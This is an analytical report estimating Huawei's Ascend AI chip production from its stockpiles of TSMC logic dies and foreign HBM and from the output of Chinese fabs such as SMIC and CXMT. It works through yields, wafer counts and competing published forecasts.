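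An enthusiast known as Kurnalsalts took apart Huawei's Kunpeng 930 server processor in 2025, and press accounts said that its computing dies came from TSMC's 5nm process and a supporting die from SMIC. TrendForce's *Huawei’s 5nm Kunpeng 930 Leak Raises Big Question* (2025) left open which foundry made the computing dies. Patel and colleagues believe it was TSMC. If they are right, Huawei got TSMC to make an advanced new design despite the ban, and could have tried the same with an Ascend.

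As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public teardown that identifies the foundry of an Ascend 950 or finds an SMIC die in a 910C. The closest examination of a 950 is in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, for which Shan and Patel (2026) measured how long each core of a working 950PR took to reach different memory addresses. The cores fell into two groups, which is consistent with a package with two logic dies. Software tests like these can help work out a chip's layout, but they don't measure the transistors or wires that would identify a foundry.

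A cross-section of a single 950 could show whether SMIC made that die. Estimating SMIC's share of the 910C would take many more samples, but perhaps few more cross-sections. SMIC's cells have different dimensions from TSMC's, so SMIC couldn't print TSMC's layout unchanged, and its version of the die would probably be a different size. If the difference was large enough, a lab that had confirmed one SMIC-made die could sort other packages by X-ray without destroying them. Ahmad and Wagner have already used X-ray scans to estimate the dimensions of memory dies inside a phone processor's package.

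## Counting the foreign dies and memory held in stock

A teardown can show that one Ascend contains a TSMC die, but not how many more of those dies Huawei has in storage. To estimate that, an analyst takes the number of dies Huawei acquired, then subtracts the dies in finished chips and those lost when packages failed:

**remaining stock = quantity acquired − (quantity in finished packages ÷ packaging yield)**

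Dividing by the packaging yield accounts for the losses. Dividing the remaining stock by yearly use gives the number of years it will last. The same calculation works for memory. Huawei publishes none of these quantities, so all of them are outside estimates.

### How Huawei got the dies

Huawei gave its chip design to Sophgo, which passed it to TSMC as its own, according to TechSpot, citing a Reuters report. Sophgo is a Chinese chip designer allied with Bitmain, a supplier of cryptocurrency-mining hardware. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo in 2024 after learning that a die it had made for the company matched one in an Ascend 910B. Sophgo denied ever having any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei, Clarke reported in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*. The United States blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025, according to Verdict.

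The formula assumes no new deliveries. That assumption is fairly safe for the 910-series die, which TSMC says it no longer makes. American rules have also made it harder for Huawei to repeat the scheme. The January 2025 foundry rule limited advanced orders to approved customers, but CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published that March, warned that an approved design company might be tempted to order on Huawei's behalf.

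Until November 2026, some Chinese companies could also buy advanced chips without a licence if an independent packaging or testing firm confirmed that the controls didn't cover them. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this exemption, according to 박 (2026), in the Korean news report *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*. In response, TSMC halted some Chinese orders on 16nm and more advanced processes until the customers get licences, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). This doesn't show that Huawei used the exemption, but anyone who assumes no new deliveries for 2025 and most of 2026 is relying on TSMC's customer checks as well as on the law.

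### Two million dies or 2.9 million

The two most quoted estimates of the die stockpile come from CSIS and SemiAnalysis. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend 910B logic dies and that Huawei had all of them. CSIS adds the words "if true" and doesn't name the officials, so readers can't check the estimate.

Patel and colleagues put the number of dies at 2.9 million, a figure that appears to come from SemiAnalysis's own model of the data-centre supply chain. They say this is enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. Those chips contain exactly 2.9 million dies, so the conversion assumes that no dies are lost in packaging. At a packaging yield of 80%, the same dies would make 640,000 910Bs and 840,000 910Cs.

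Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, gave a similar estimate a week earlier. He said TSMC had made nearly three million chips matching the design Sophgo ordered, and that they had probably ended up with Huawei, according to BusinessWorld's *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe*. The agreement makes both estimates somewhat more credible, but they may share a source.

CSIS's figure of "more than two million" dies is a minimum, so 2.9 million doesn't contradict it. People who calculate that Huawei could make at most a million 910Cs mistakenly treat that minimum as a best estimate. The better single starting figure is 2.9 million, with 2.0 million as the low case.

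Even if 2.9 million is correct, Huawei may not have had that many dies at the start of 2024. Heim counted chips made "in recent years", and any that went into Ascends before 2024 had already left the stockpile. Patel and colleagues assign all 2.9 million to production in 2024 and 2025, which suggests they don't think many were used earlier.

### Checking the count against the price

The total Huawei paid for wafers gives a rough check on the number of dies. Epoch AI and Patel et al. both say Huawei bought about $500 million of 7nm wafers from TSMC through Sophgo. If that total and 2.9 million dies together imply an absurd price per wafer, at least one of the two figures must be wrong.

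The first step is to work out how many dies fit on a wafer. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², equal to 106 dies of 665 mm². But dies are rectangular and the wafer is round, so many of those at the edge would be incomplete. A standard approximation corrects for this, where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of the die:

**dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)**

The result is 80, which is also CSIS's estimate.

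If 80% of those dies work, each wafer supplies 64 working dies. (This 80% is the foundry's yield, separate from the packaging yield, which is also 80% in Epoch AI's model.) TSMC would have needed about 45,300 wafers to supply 2.9 million working dies, so $500 million works out to about $11,000 per wafer.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, modelled TSMC's prices in 2020 at $9,346 for a 7nm wafer and $16,988 for a 5nm wafer. Later reporting gives the model some support. DigiTimes put the price of a 3nm wafer at over $20,000, 25% more than a 5nm wafer, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Will Reportedly Charge $20,000 Per 3nm Wafer*. That implies about $16,000 for a 5nm wafer, close to CSET's figure. The $11,000 that Sophgo seems to have paid is 18% above CSET's 7nm price, which is believable for a customer much smaller than Apple or Nvidia.

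The check is weaker than it looks because only TSMC and its customer know the yield. CSIS says about 41.5% of Nvidia's dies were free of defects when Nvidia moved to TSMC's 7nm process in 2020. Huawei's yield was probably higher because its die is smaller than Nvidia's largest one, TSMC had several more years to improve the process, and a die with a faulty core can still be usable. The table shows the wafer price each combination would imply if the total was $500 million.

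| Working dies | Share of dies that work | Wafers | Price per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 million | 80% | 45,300 | $11,000 |
| 2.9 million | 60% | 60,400 | $8,300 |
| 2.9 million | 41.5% | 87,300 | $5,700 |
| 2.0 million | 80% | 31,300 | $16,000 |
| 2.0 million | 60% | 41,700 | $12,000 |
| 2.0 million | 41.5% | 60,200 | $8,300 |

At CSET's price, $500 million buys about 53,500 wafers, with 4.3 million dies on them. Huawei would get 2.9 million working dies at a yield of 68%, or 2.0 million at 47%. Both yields are plausible, so we can't use the price check to determine which estimate is right, but it makes a stockpile of half a million or ten million dies very unlikely.

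The dollar figure may not be independent of the die count, because Patel and colleagues published both in the same article and could have calculated one from the other. TSMC's possible fine doesn't confirm the dollar figure either. Reuters's sources said the fine could exceed $1 billion, and the rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, according to BusinessWorld, which implies transactions of at least $500 million. But that report came out a week before the SemiAnalysis article, so SemiAnalysis could have got its $500 million by halving the fine. When the report appeared, the Commerce Department had not taken any official action against TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*.

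### Running down the die stockpile

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and forecast 805,000 for 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. We assume that all the other chips were 910Bs, with one logic die each.

| Year | 910Bs | 910Cs | Dies in finished chips | Dies used at 80% packaging yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 507,000 | 0 | 507,000 | 634,000 |
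| 2025 | 152,000 | 653,000 | 1,458,000 | 1,823,000 |
| Both | 659,000 | 653,000 | 1,965,000 | 2,456,000 |

A stockpile of 2.9 million dies could have supplied every Ascend shipped in both years, with about 440,000 dies to spare. This matters for estimates of SMIC's capacity because Huawei's shipments of 1.3 million Ascends over the two years don't by themselves prove that SMIC made any of the dies. Teardowns that found only TSMC dies are consistent with the stockpile having supplied every Ascend.

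If Huawei instead had two million TSMC dies, it would have been about 460,000 short over the two years, and SMIC would have had to make at least that many. If Huawei used the TSMC dies first and production was steady, the stockpile would have run out around the end of September 2025.

The next table starts with 2.9 million dies and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | TSMC dies used by end of 2025 | TSMC dies left | 910Cs they could make |
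|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, as above | 2.46 million | 440,000 | 180,000 |
| Packaging yield is 75% | 2.62 million | 280,000 | 105,000 |
| Packaging yield is 90% | 2.18 million | 720,000 | 320,000 |
| 40% of 2024's shipments were 910Cs | 2.71 million | 190,000 | 76,000 |
| SMIC made 25% of the dies used in 2025 | 2.00 million | 900,000 | 360,000 |
| SMIC made 50% of the dies used in 2025 | 1.55 million | 1.36 million | 540,000 |

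The 75% packaging yield comes from industry sources who spoke to CSIS in early 2025. The 2.9 million dies would cover both years at any yield of at least 68%. Using one yield for both chips probably overstates the losses slightly, because a 910B has fewer parts that can fail.

SMIC's contribution matters more than any other assumption in the table and has the least direct evidence. It also makes the best-known forecast of when the stockpile will run out hard to interpret. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months, or by early June 2026. The baseline agrees well with this. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 430,000 910Cs in 2026, which would use about 90,000 dies a month. At that rate, 440,000 dies would last five months, until the end of May. At the faster rate of 2025, they would last only until late March.

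But the same SemiAnalysis article forecast that SMIC would make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, or nearly 2.5 million dies. Huawei needed only 1.8 million that year. If Huawei had used SMIC's dies as they arrived, it would have used little of the TSMC stockpile in 2025, and the stockpile couldn't have run out by June. The two forecasts are compatible only if Huawei used the TSMC dies first and stored SMIC's, or if SMIC made far fewer than expected.

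Even a modest contribution from SMIC would make the stock of TSMC dies last much longer. If SMIC made a quarter of the dies used in 2025, the remaining TSMC dies would last until about November 2026 if 90,000 were used a month. If it made half, they would last into 2027. Any SMIC dies used during 2026 would stretch the stock further. "Mid-2026" is therefore a reasonable estimate only for someone who believes that SMIC made few 910-series dies.

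### The chips around the Ascends

The die stockpile includes only Ascend dies, not the network switches and server processors that TSMC may also be making for Huawei's supernodes. Patel and colleagues think Huawei is stockpiling the switches too.

A supernode isn't much use without switches. In the 910C version, 12 racks hold 32 Ascends each, and another four hold only the switches that connect them. If Huawei ran out of switches, it couldn't build more of these systems, even with plenty of Ascends.

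There is no public estimate of how many of these chips Huawei has, so the stockpile formula can't be applied to them. Losing them could still reduce Ascend output, because SMIC would have to make the replacements. Patel and colleagues think that making the networking equipment alone would significantly reduce Ascend production. The server processors may be harder to replace than the Ascend dies if they came from TSMC's 5nm process, which is denser than anything SMIC offers.

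The November 2026 rule could also affect these chips more than the Ascend dies. Huawei already has its TSMC-made Ascend dies, so a new rule can't remove them. If it was still receiving switches and processors through other companies, the rule could reduce that supply.

### The memory stockpile

Chinese companies acquired 13 million HBM stacks from abroad, according to Patel and colleagues. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including seven million in the rush of December 2024, just before the American controls took full effect. The remaining 1.6 million came from other suppliers or by other routes.

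At eight stacks per 910C, 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million chips, the number Patel and colleagues give. As with the logic dies, this assumes every package works. With a packaging yield of 80%, the total falls to 1.3 million. Also, not all the memory went to Huawei, and Huawei used some of it in 910Bs, which have four stacks each.

Epoch AI works out how much Huawei had left at the start of 2026. It assumes that each stack holds 16 GB, that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million, and that 80% of packages work. It then subtracts the memory in about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, which it takes to be Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025. The calculation is easier to follow in stacks:

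| Step | Stacks |
|---|---|
| Acquired by Chinese companies | 13.0 million |
| Huawei's 80% share | 10.4 million |
| In 300,000 910Bs, at four each | 1.2 million |
| In 610,000 910Cs, at eight each | 4.9 million |
| Used, including packaging losses | 7.6 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

Each finished 910C uses up an average of ten stacks, so 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 chips.

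This result is much less certain than the 13 million it starts from, because it is the difference between two large numbers and a small error in either can change it a lot.

| Assumption | Stacks left | 910Cs they could make |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's assumptions | 2.8 million | 280,000 |
| Huawei received 70% of the stacks | 1.5 million | 150,000 |
| Huawei received 90% of the stacks | 4.1 million | 410,000 |
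| Packaging yield is 75% | 2.3 million | 215,000 |
| All of SemiAnalysis's 2024 and 2025 shipments used the stockpile | 0.6 million | 57,000 |

The last row helps explain why SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI disagree about when the memory ran out. SemiAnalysis expected a shortage by the end of 2025, as China used up its foreign HBM. Epoch AI thinks the stockpile lasted into 2026. If the 13 million stacks include memory that arrived early in 2024, that year's 910Bs used some of it, and almost nothing remained by 2026. If most of the stacks arrived in the last months of 2024, as Epoch AI assumes, chips made earlier that year must have used other memory.

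Samsung's seven million stacks in one month support Epoch AI's timing, but they are only slightly more than half of the total. The dates of the remaining six million could change the answer by a factor of five.

CSIS provides a looser check from industry sources, who told it in early 2025 that Huawei had enough HBM, mostly from Samsung, for at least a full year of planned production. That stock would last until about the start of 2026, though the estimate depends on production plans that CSIS doesn't give.

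### Memory that arrived after the controls

Epoch AI's higher estimate, 430,000 910Cs, adds memory that reached China in 2025 despite the controls. The best-documented route used a gap in the rules, which covered HBM sold on its own but allowed a chip containing HBM if its computing power was low enough. Patel and colleagues think CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's HBM distributor in Greater China, sold stacks to Faraday, a chip design-services company. In their account, Faraday had the stacks packaged with a cheap 16nm logic die and shipped the result to China, where the buyers could remove the memory and discard the rest. They also think the packages used weak solder that melts at a low temperature, to make the memory easier to remove.

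Epoch AI estimates the quantity of restricted HBM from the monthly revenue that CoAsia and Faraday publish. It treats all revenue above their normal level as sales of this memory, converts the money to memory at $15 per gigabyte, and assumes that 80% went to Huawei. In its model, Huawei used this memory in 910Cs during 2025, which left enough of its older stockpile to make another 150,000 910Cs in 2026.

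Making 150,000 910Cs would take about 24 million gigabytes of HBM at an 80% packaging yield. Huawei's 80% share would imply total sales of 30 million gigabytes, worth about $450 million at $15 per gigabyte. If the real price was $30 per gigabyte, the same revenue would represent half as much memory, and Huawei would have stockpiled enough for only 75,000 chips. Some of the extra revenue may have had nothing to do with HBM. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate "highly speculative" and says to treat it as a scenario.

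The type of memory is also in doubt. Epoch AI assumes that the smuggled stacks were HBM3 or HBM3E, which are newer than the HBM2E in the stockpile. Patel and colleagues say that CoAsia was shipping HBM2E. This makes little difference to 2025, since both sources date the deliveries to a period when the 910C was Huawei's main product. It matters more for 2026, for which Epoch AI counts 80,000 Ascend 950DTs made with smuggled memory. HBM2E is too slow for that chip, so Huawei would have to use it in more 910Cs instead.

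By September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed this route had closed, because the companies' revenue had returned to normal after SemiAnalysis exposed it. They thought other routes might still be open. A cautious figure for the start of 2026 is therefore 280,000 910Cs, with the other 150,000 listed separately as an assumption.

### Matching the dies to the memory

Huawei needs both TSMC dies and foreign memory from its stockpiles to make a 910C from foreign parts. In the baseline, the TSMC dies left at the start of 2026 were enough for 180,000 910Cs, while the memory was enough for 280,000, or 430,000 counting the smuggled supply. Logic dies would be scarcer than memory, contrary to the usual view that memory limits Huawei.

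SMIC probably accounts for the difference. Making 430,000 910Cs takes about 1.08 million dies, about 630,000 more than the baseline leaves. SMIC could have made about 35% of the dies Huawei used in 2025, which would have preserved more of the TSMC stockpile, or it could have made the missing dies in 2026. Either amount is far less than Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to produce. Epoch AI's estimate for the 910C is therefore plausible, but it depends on Chinese-made dies that no published teardown has found.

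If SMIC made more than that, Huawei would use up the foreign memory first and have TSMC dies left over. It couldn't put them into the 950, which uses a different die. It could pair them with Chinese HBM, but only by taking memory away from the 950DT. In that case, the die stockpile might never reach zero, and the date when Huawei stopped making 910Cs would mark when it ran out of memory rather than dies.

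Liang (2026) reports in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the chip had sold out there by late August 2026. This could be because the stockpile of either dies or memory was nearly empty. It could also be because demand had grown, as Chinese buyers were short of Nvidia's chips at the time.

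## Estimating what Chinese fabs make themselves

Once Huawei has used up its foreign stocks, its output depends on what Chinese fabs can supply each year. For logic dies, the estimate is a product of four numbers:

**working dies per month = wafer starts per month × share given to AI chips × dies per wafer × yield**

The number of dies per wafer can be calculated from the size of the die. Outsiders have to estimate the other three, and their totals for the same year differ by a factor of four. A die counts as Chinese here if a Chinese fab made it, as in China's official test of origin.

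### How many wafers

Patel and colleagues estimate SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below as 45,000 wafer starts per month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They call this estimate conservative. According to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), Nikkei's sources gave a much lower figure in February 2026 of fewer than 20,000 wafers a month for the whole country, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years.

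Nikkei's figure is for output and SemiAnalysis's is for capacity, but idle machines probably don't explain much of the gap, because SMIC as a whole was using 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). The higher figure may include lines that could run a 7nm-class process but are making something else. According to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading edge chip output by 5x in two years*, the bank UBS estimates China's total capacity at 22/28nm and below at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month. That supports the lower figure, because it would leave little room for 45,000 at 7nm alone.

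An executive told Nikkei Asia for *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* that SMIC doesn't describe any of its facilities as "advanced", so its published totals can't show how much advanced capacity it has. They do limit how fast that capacity can have grown. According to AnySilicon, SMIC added about 8,000 300 mm wafers a month of capacity across all its processes in the second quarter of 2026. The Financial Times had reported that SMIC planned to double its 7nm capacity during 2026. That would mean adding an average of more than 11,000 wafers a month of capacity each quarter if SMIC started from 45,000 wafers a month, or 5,000 if it started from 20,000. One quarter may not be typical, but the plan is more plausible with the lower starting figure. It seems best to use both 20,000 and 45,000 in the calculation.

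Other Chinese fabs may add to this output. Hua Hong Group, China's second-largest foundry, can reportedly now make 7nm-class chips and expects to reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

Fabs linked to Huawei are harder to count. The same Financial Times report, from August 2025, described three plants dedicated to Huawei's AI chips, one due to start by the end of 2025 and two in 2026. Together they could produce more than SMIC does on similar lines. Huawei told the newspaper that it had no plans for its own plants, according to The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production*. Patel and colleagues nonetheless believe that Huawei owns and runs them. They estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, which would make it the world's fourth-largest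 buyer.

Later reports allege a network of 11 fabs behind state-owned fronts, which Huawei also denies. ChinaTechNews's *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026), which relays those reports, says Huawei still relied on SMIC for its processors in July 2026. Tom's Hardware describes two Huawei-linked companies, PengXinWei and Dongguan Guangmao, as building pilot lines, which normally process few wafers. A reasonable base estimate of these plants' Ascend output in 2026 is therefore zero. Any output above that should be added to SMIC's figure, not to Nikkei's, which already covers the whole country.

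New capacity also takes months to produce finished chips. JP Morgan's analysts think SMIC needs about six months to process a 7nm-class wafer, plus two more for packaging and assembly, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. TSMC takes 90 to 100 days to process a comparable wafer. At SMIC's pace, Ascends finished in 2026 began as wafers between about May 2025 and April 2026. Estimates of 2026 output should therefore use SemiAnalysis's capacity figure of 45,000, since its figure of 60,000 for the end of 2026 affects only 2027 output.

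### From a phone chip's yield to an Ascend's

SMIC doesn't publish its yields, so outsiders have to infer them from a simple defect model, yield = e^(−DA), where D is the defect density and A is the die area. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Kirin 9020 dies work, which implies a defect density of 0.0026 per mm², or about one defect for every 380 mm² of wafer. At that density, a 910C die has 1.7 defects on average and an Ascend 950 die has 1.0, so the model gives yields of 18% and 35%.

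There is a shortcut. A die that is *n* times as large has a yield equal to the smaller die's yield raised to the power *n*. The 910C die is 4.9 times the size of the Kirin, so its yield is 0.70 to the power 4.9. Small changes in the phone chip's yield therefore have a very large effect on the Ascend's. A wafer holds about 80 of the 910C's dies or 143 of the 950's, which gives:

| Assumed yield of the phone chip | 910C die yield | Working 910C dies per wafer | 950 die yield | Working 950 dies per wafer |
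|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 3 | 13% | 19 |
| 60% | 8% | 7 | 23% | 32 |
| 70% | 18% | 14 | 35% | 50 |
| 80% | 34% | 27 | 52% | 75 |
| 90% | 60% | 48 | 74% | 105 |

Raising the phone chip's assumed yield from 60% to 80% quadruples the estimated number of working 910C dies. Nobody outside SMIC and its customers knows that yield to within 20 points, so any count of SMIC's Ascend dies is about as uncertain as this table shows.

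The estimated yields for the 950 could also be too high. SMIC made the Kirin 9020 on N+2, while Epoch AI expects the 950 to use the finer N+3, which probably has more defects. Huawei can still use some dies with faulty cores switched off, which would offset some of this.

### Twenty thousand wafers

Patel and colleagues write that SMIC needs at most 20,000 wafers a month to make "millions of Ascend die per month", but that many wafers hold only 1.6 million of the 910C's dies, so even a process with no defects would fall short of two million. At a yield of 18%, the same wafers supply about 280,000 working dies a month, or 3.4 million a year.

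The sentence almost certainly should say "per year", and Tom's Hardware gives the figure as several million chips annually. Anyone who copies the original wording would overstate the figure by a factor of twelve, which would make the supply of logic dies look almost unlimited.

For the smaller 950 die, 20,000 wafers a month would supply about a million working dies at a 35% yield, and supplying two million would require a 70% yield.

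### Why the smaller die points to SMIC

The yield table supports Epoch AI's view that Huawei shrank its dies to suit SMIC, because shrinking a die raises yield much more on a process with many defects.

At a phone-chip yield of 70%, a wafer provides about 20,200 mm² of working silicon as the smaller 950 dies, more than twice the roughly 9,400 mm² it provides as 910C dies. At 90%, the smaller dies provide only about a third more. A designer using a process with few defects would therefore give up computing power in each package for a modest saving. Huawei gains much more on SMIC's process, where a wafer of 950 dies provides about 3.5 times as many packages as a wafer of 910C dies and about 2.3 times the total computing power in H100-equivalents, although each package is weaker.

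TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also treats smaller dies, joined by advanced packaging, as the way for Chinese designers to get reasonable yields in large volumes. Unlike a cross-section, this evidence doesn't show which foundry made a chip, but it explains the choice of smaller dies, which would otherwise look like a step backwards.

### Published counts of Chinese-made dies

JP Morgan expected Chinese fabs to make 600,000 to 650,000 dies for Huawei in 2025 and 800,000 to 850,000 in 2026. It counted "700 mm²-equivalent" dies so that designs of different sizes could be added together. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to make nearly 2.5 million for Huawei in 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that SemiAnalysis also forecast up to 1.2 million dies in the last quarter of 2025 and more than five million in the last quarter of 2026.

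We can compare these by the number of wafers each would take. The first column of wafer counts uses the defect density derived above, which gives yields of 18% for a 665 mm² die and 16% for a 700 mm² die. The second column assumes a 50% yield.

| Estimate | Dies | Wafers per month at the derived yield | Wafers per month at 50% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| JP Morgan, 2025 | 625,000 in the year | 4,300 | 1,400 |
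| JP Morgan, 2026 | 825,000 in the year | 5,600 | 1,800 |
| SemiAnalysis, 2025 | 2.5 million in the year | 15,000 | 5,200 |
| SemiAnalysis, late 2025 | 1.2 million in a quarter | 28,000 | 10,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, late 2026 | 5 million in a quarter | 118,000 | 42,000 |

The two estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four, and either yield or wafer allocation could explain the whole gap. With 5,000 wafers a month, SMIC would make about 850,000 dies at an 18% yield and 2.4 million at 50%, so analysts who agree on how many wafers Huawei gets could still disagree by nearly as much as JP Morgan and SemiAnalysis do. Even at the lower yield, JP Morgan's figures require well under the 20,000 wafers that Nikkei reports for China's advanced output. SemiAnalysis's figures require either a much better process or most of that output.

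The forecast of five million in one quarter is inconsistent with its own assumptions, which Tom's Hardware says are half of SMIC's output and a yield below 50%. Half of 60,000 wafers a month is 90,000 wafers in a quarter, which hold 7.2 million dies, so five million would require a yield of 69%. Five million over a whole year would require only 17%. The forecast may reflect the same confusion of time periods as the claim about 20,000 wafers.

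For 2025, JP Morgan's estimate looks closer to the truth. As a rough check, if Huawei had 2.9 million TSMC dies, it needed about 630,000 more to make all the 910Cs that Epoch AI counts through 2026. That is almost exactly what JP Morgan expected Chinese fabs to make in 2025. The match could be a coincidence, since the shortfall depends on several uncertain numbers, but 2.5 million Chinese dies in 2025 would have left Huawei with far more logic dies than it has shown any sign of using.

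Huawei's 2026 target of up to 1.6 million dies includes dies already in inventory, according to people quoted in a Bloomberg report that the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog carries. The target therefore covers all the dies Huawei would have available, and SMIC's production is only part of that total.

### Chinese HBM

CXMT had capacity for about 265,000 memory wafers a month at the end of 2025, but only about 5,000 of them went to HBM, according to *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026). Wang, Xie and Patel expect HBM to take nearly 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 55,000 by the end of 2027.

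One reason for the slow start is that ordinary memory currently earns CXMT higher margins than HBM. A wafer of ordinary memory also holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. DDR and LPDDR, the standard memories for computers and phones, made up about 99% of CXMT's revenue in 2025, and CXMT's prospectus for a stock-market listing doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to move more wafers to HBM mainly because the Chinese government wants it to.

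HBM production also loses dies at two stages. Wang and colleagues estimate that 35% of CXMT's dies for eight-layer HBM3 pass testing and that 70% of stacks survive assembly, so about a quarter of the dies end up in a working stack. Adding layers lowers the assembly yield because thin dies can crack, warp or overheat. If every layer carries the same risk, a 70% yield for eight layers falls to 59% for twelve. CXMT can build each of the Ascend 950DT's 24 GB stacks from twelve 16-gigabit dies, which are harder to stack, or from eight 24-gigabit dies.

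The 240,000 Ascends that Epoch AI expects to contain Chinese HBM in 2026 are all 950DTs. Each has four HBM stacks, so Huawei would need about 1.2 million stacks if 80% of packages work. Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all the output of XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker that Epoch AI models at a tenth of CXMT's size. These assumptions imply that CXMT makes about 1.4 million stacks and XMC makes about 140,000.

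In 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about two million memory stacks in 2026. Their forecast was for the 910C's 16 GB stacks, so it comes to 32 million gigabytes in total. The later estimate comes to 37 million gigabytes, so the two are closer than their stack counts suggest.

Both are models, and neither rests on a count of finished stacks. The reports from 2026 conflict:

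- In January, CXMT planned to begin mass production of HBM3 during the year and had sent samples to Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*.
- ZDNet Korea later reported that CXMT was still testing its HBM3 and was unlikely to mass-produce it within the year, according to Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*.
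- ET News, another Korean outlet, reported that CXMT was converting about 20% of its DRAM output to HBM, according to Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year*.
- In August, CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, the next generation, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*.
- In late October, CXMT expected to begin limited production of HBM3E within two months, with yields of only 20% to 30%, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026).

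The 20% claim is the outlier. It would mean about 70,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, more than twice what Wang and colleagues expect, and CXMT's filings show almost no HBM revenue. The yields in the Reuters report fit Wang and colleagues' model much better. SK Hynix's yields, for comparison, are about 70%. One of Reuters's sources said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in testing.

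Together, the reports suggest that 240,000 is more likely to be too high than too low for 2026. Because it takes five months to go from wafer to finished chip, only wafers that CXMT started by about the end of July could be used in chips finished this year. In June, Wang and colleagues still described CXMT's HBM allocation as very limited and thought the company was struggling to make even eight-layer HBM3 reliably. HBM3E from a production line that starts in November or December will go into chips finished in 2027.

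Some 950DTs exist, and they contain fast memory that Huawei calls HiZQ 2.0. Huawei hasn't disclosed where or how this memory is made, according to TrendForce. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to use a custom HBM that doesn't follow the industry standard. If so, reports about CXMT's standard HBM3 and HBM3E could miss part of its output.

### The 950PR and its slower memory

Half of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, a number that comes from a reported Huawei plan. Epoch AI thinks these chips use something like LPDDR, which would let them avoid the HBM shortage. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reported that in September 2026 CXMT announced mass production of a new generation of DRAM and two larger LPDDR5X chips.

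At 128 GB each, 750,000 chips need 96 million GB of memory, or 120 million GB if Huawei loses a fifth in packaging. That is more than three times all the Chinese HBM in Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's HBM figures imply very roughly 350 GB per wafer. If ordinary memory yields three times as much, the 950PR needs about 10,000 wafers a month, only about 3% of what CXMT processes.

The claim that this memory is Chinese is an inference. Epoch AI says only that CXMT could supply it, and Huawei has disclosed no more about the 950PR's memory than about the 950DT's.

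The 950PR moves data to and from memory at 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. Patel and colleagues considered LPDDR unsuitable for running leading language models at scale and for the reinforcement learning that now takes up much of training. Epoch AI is less dismissive because a data centre can use 950PRs only to read prompts and use chips with HBM to write the answers. The 950PR is therefore mostly useful alongside faster chips, and 750,000 of them can't replace the same number of 910Cs.

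### Whether SMIC can supply the logic to match

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s of both kinds, which need about 2.7 million logic dies if 80% of packages work. The 910Cs need perhaps 630,000 dies beyond the TSMC stockpile. Huawei's phones and Cambricon's AI chips compete for the same wafers. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) count 15 contenders in all.

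Phone processors are attractive to SMIC because making them wastes little of each wafer. One wafer supplies about 320 Kirins, at a phone-chip yield of 70%, or 14 dies for the 910C. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year, and the table uses 30 million as an example. The Cambricon figure is JP Morgan's forecast for 2026.

| Product | Wafers per month if phone chips yield 70% | Wafers per month if phone chips yield 60% |
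|---|---|---|
| 2.7 million Ascend 950 dies | 4,400 | 6,900 |
| 630,000 dies for the 910C | 3,700 | 7,800 |
| 30 million phone processors | 7,800 | 9,100 |
| 325,000 large Cambricon dies | 2,200 | 4,900 |
| Total | 18,100 | 28,700 |

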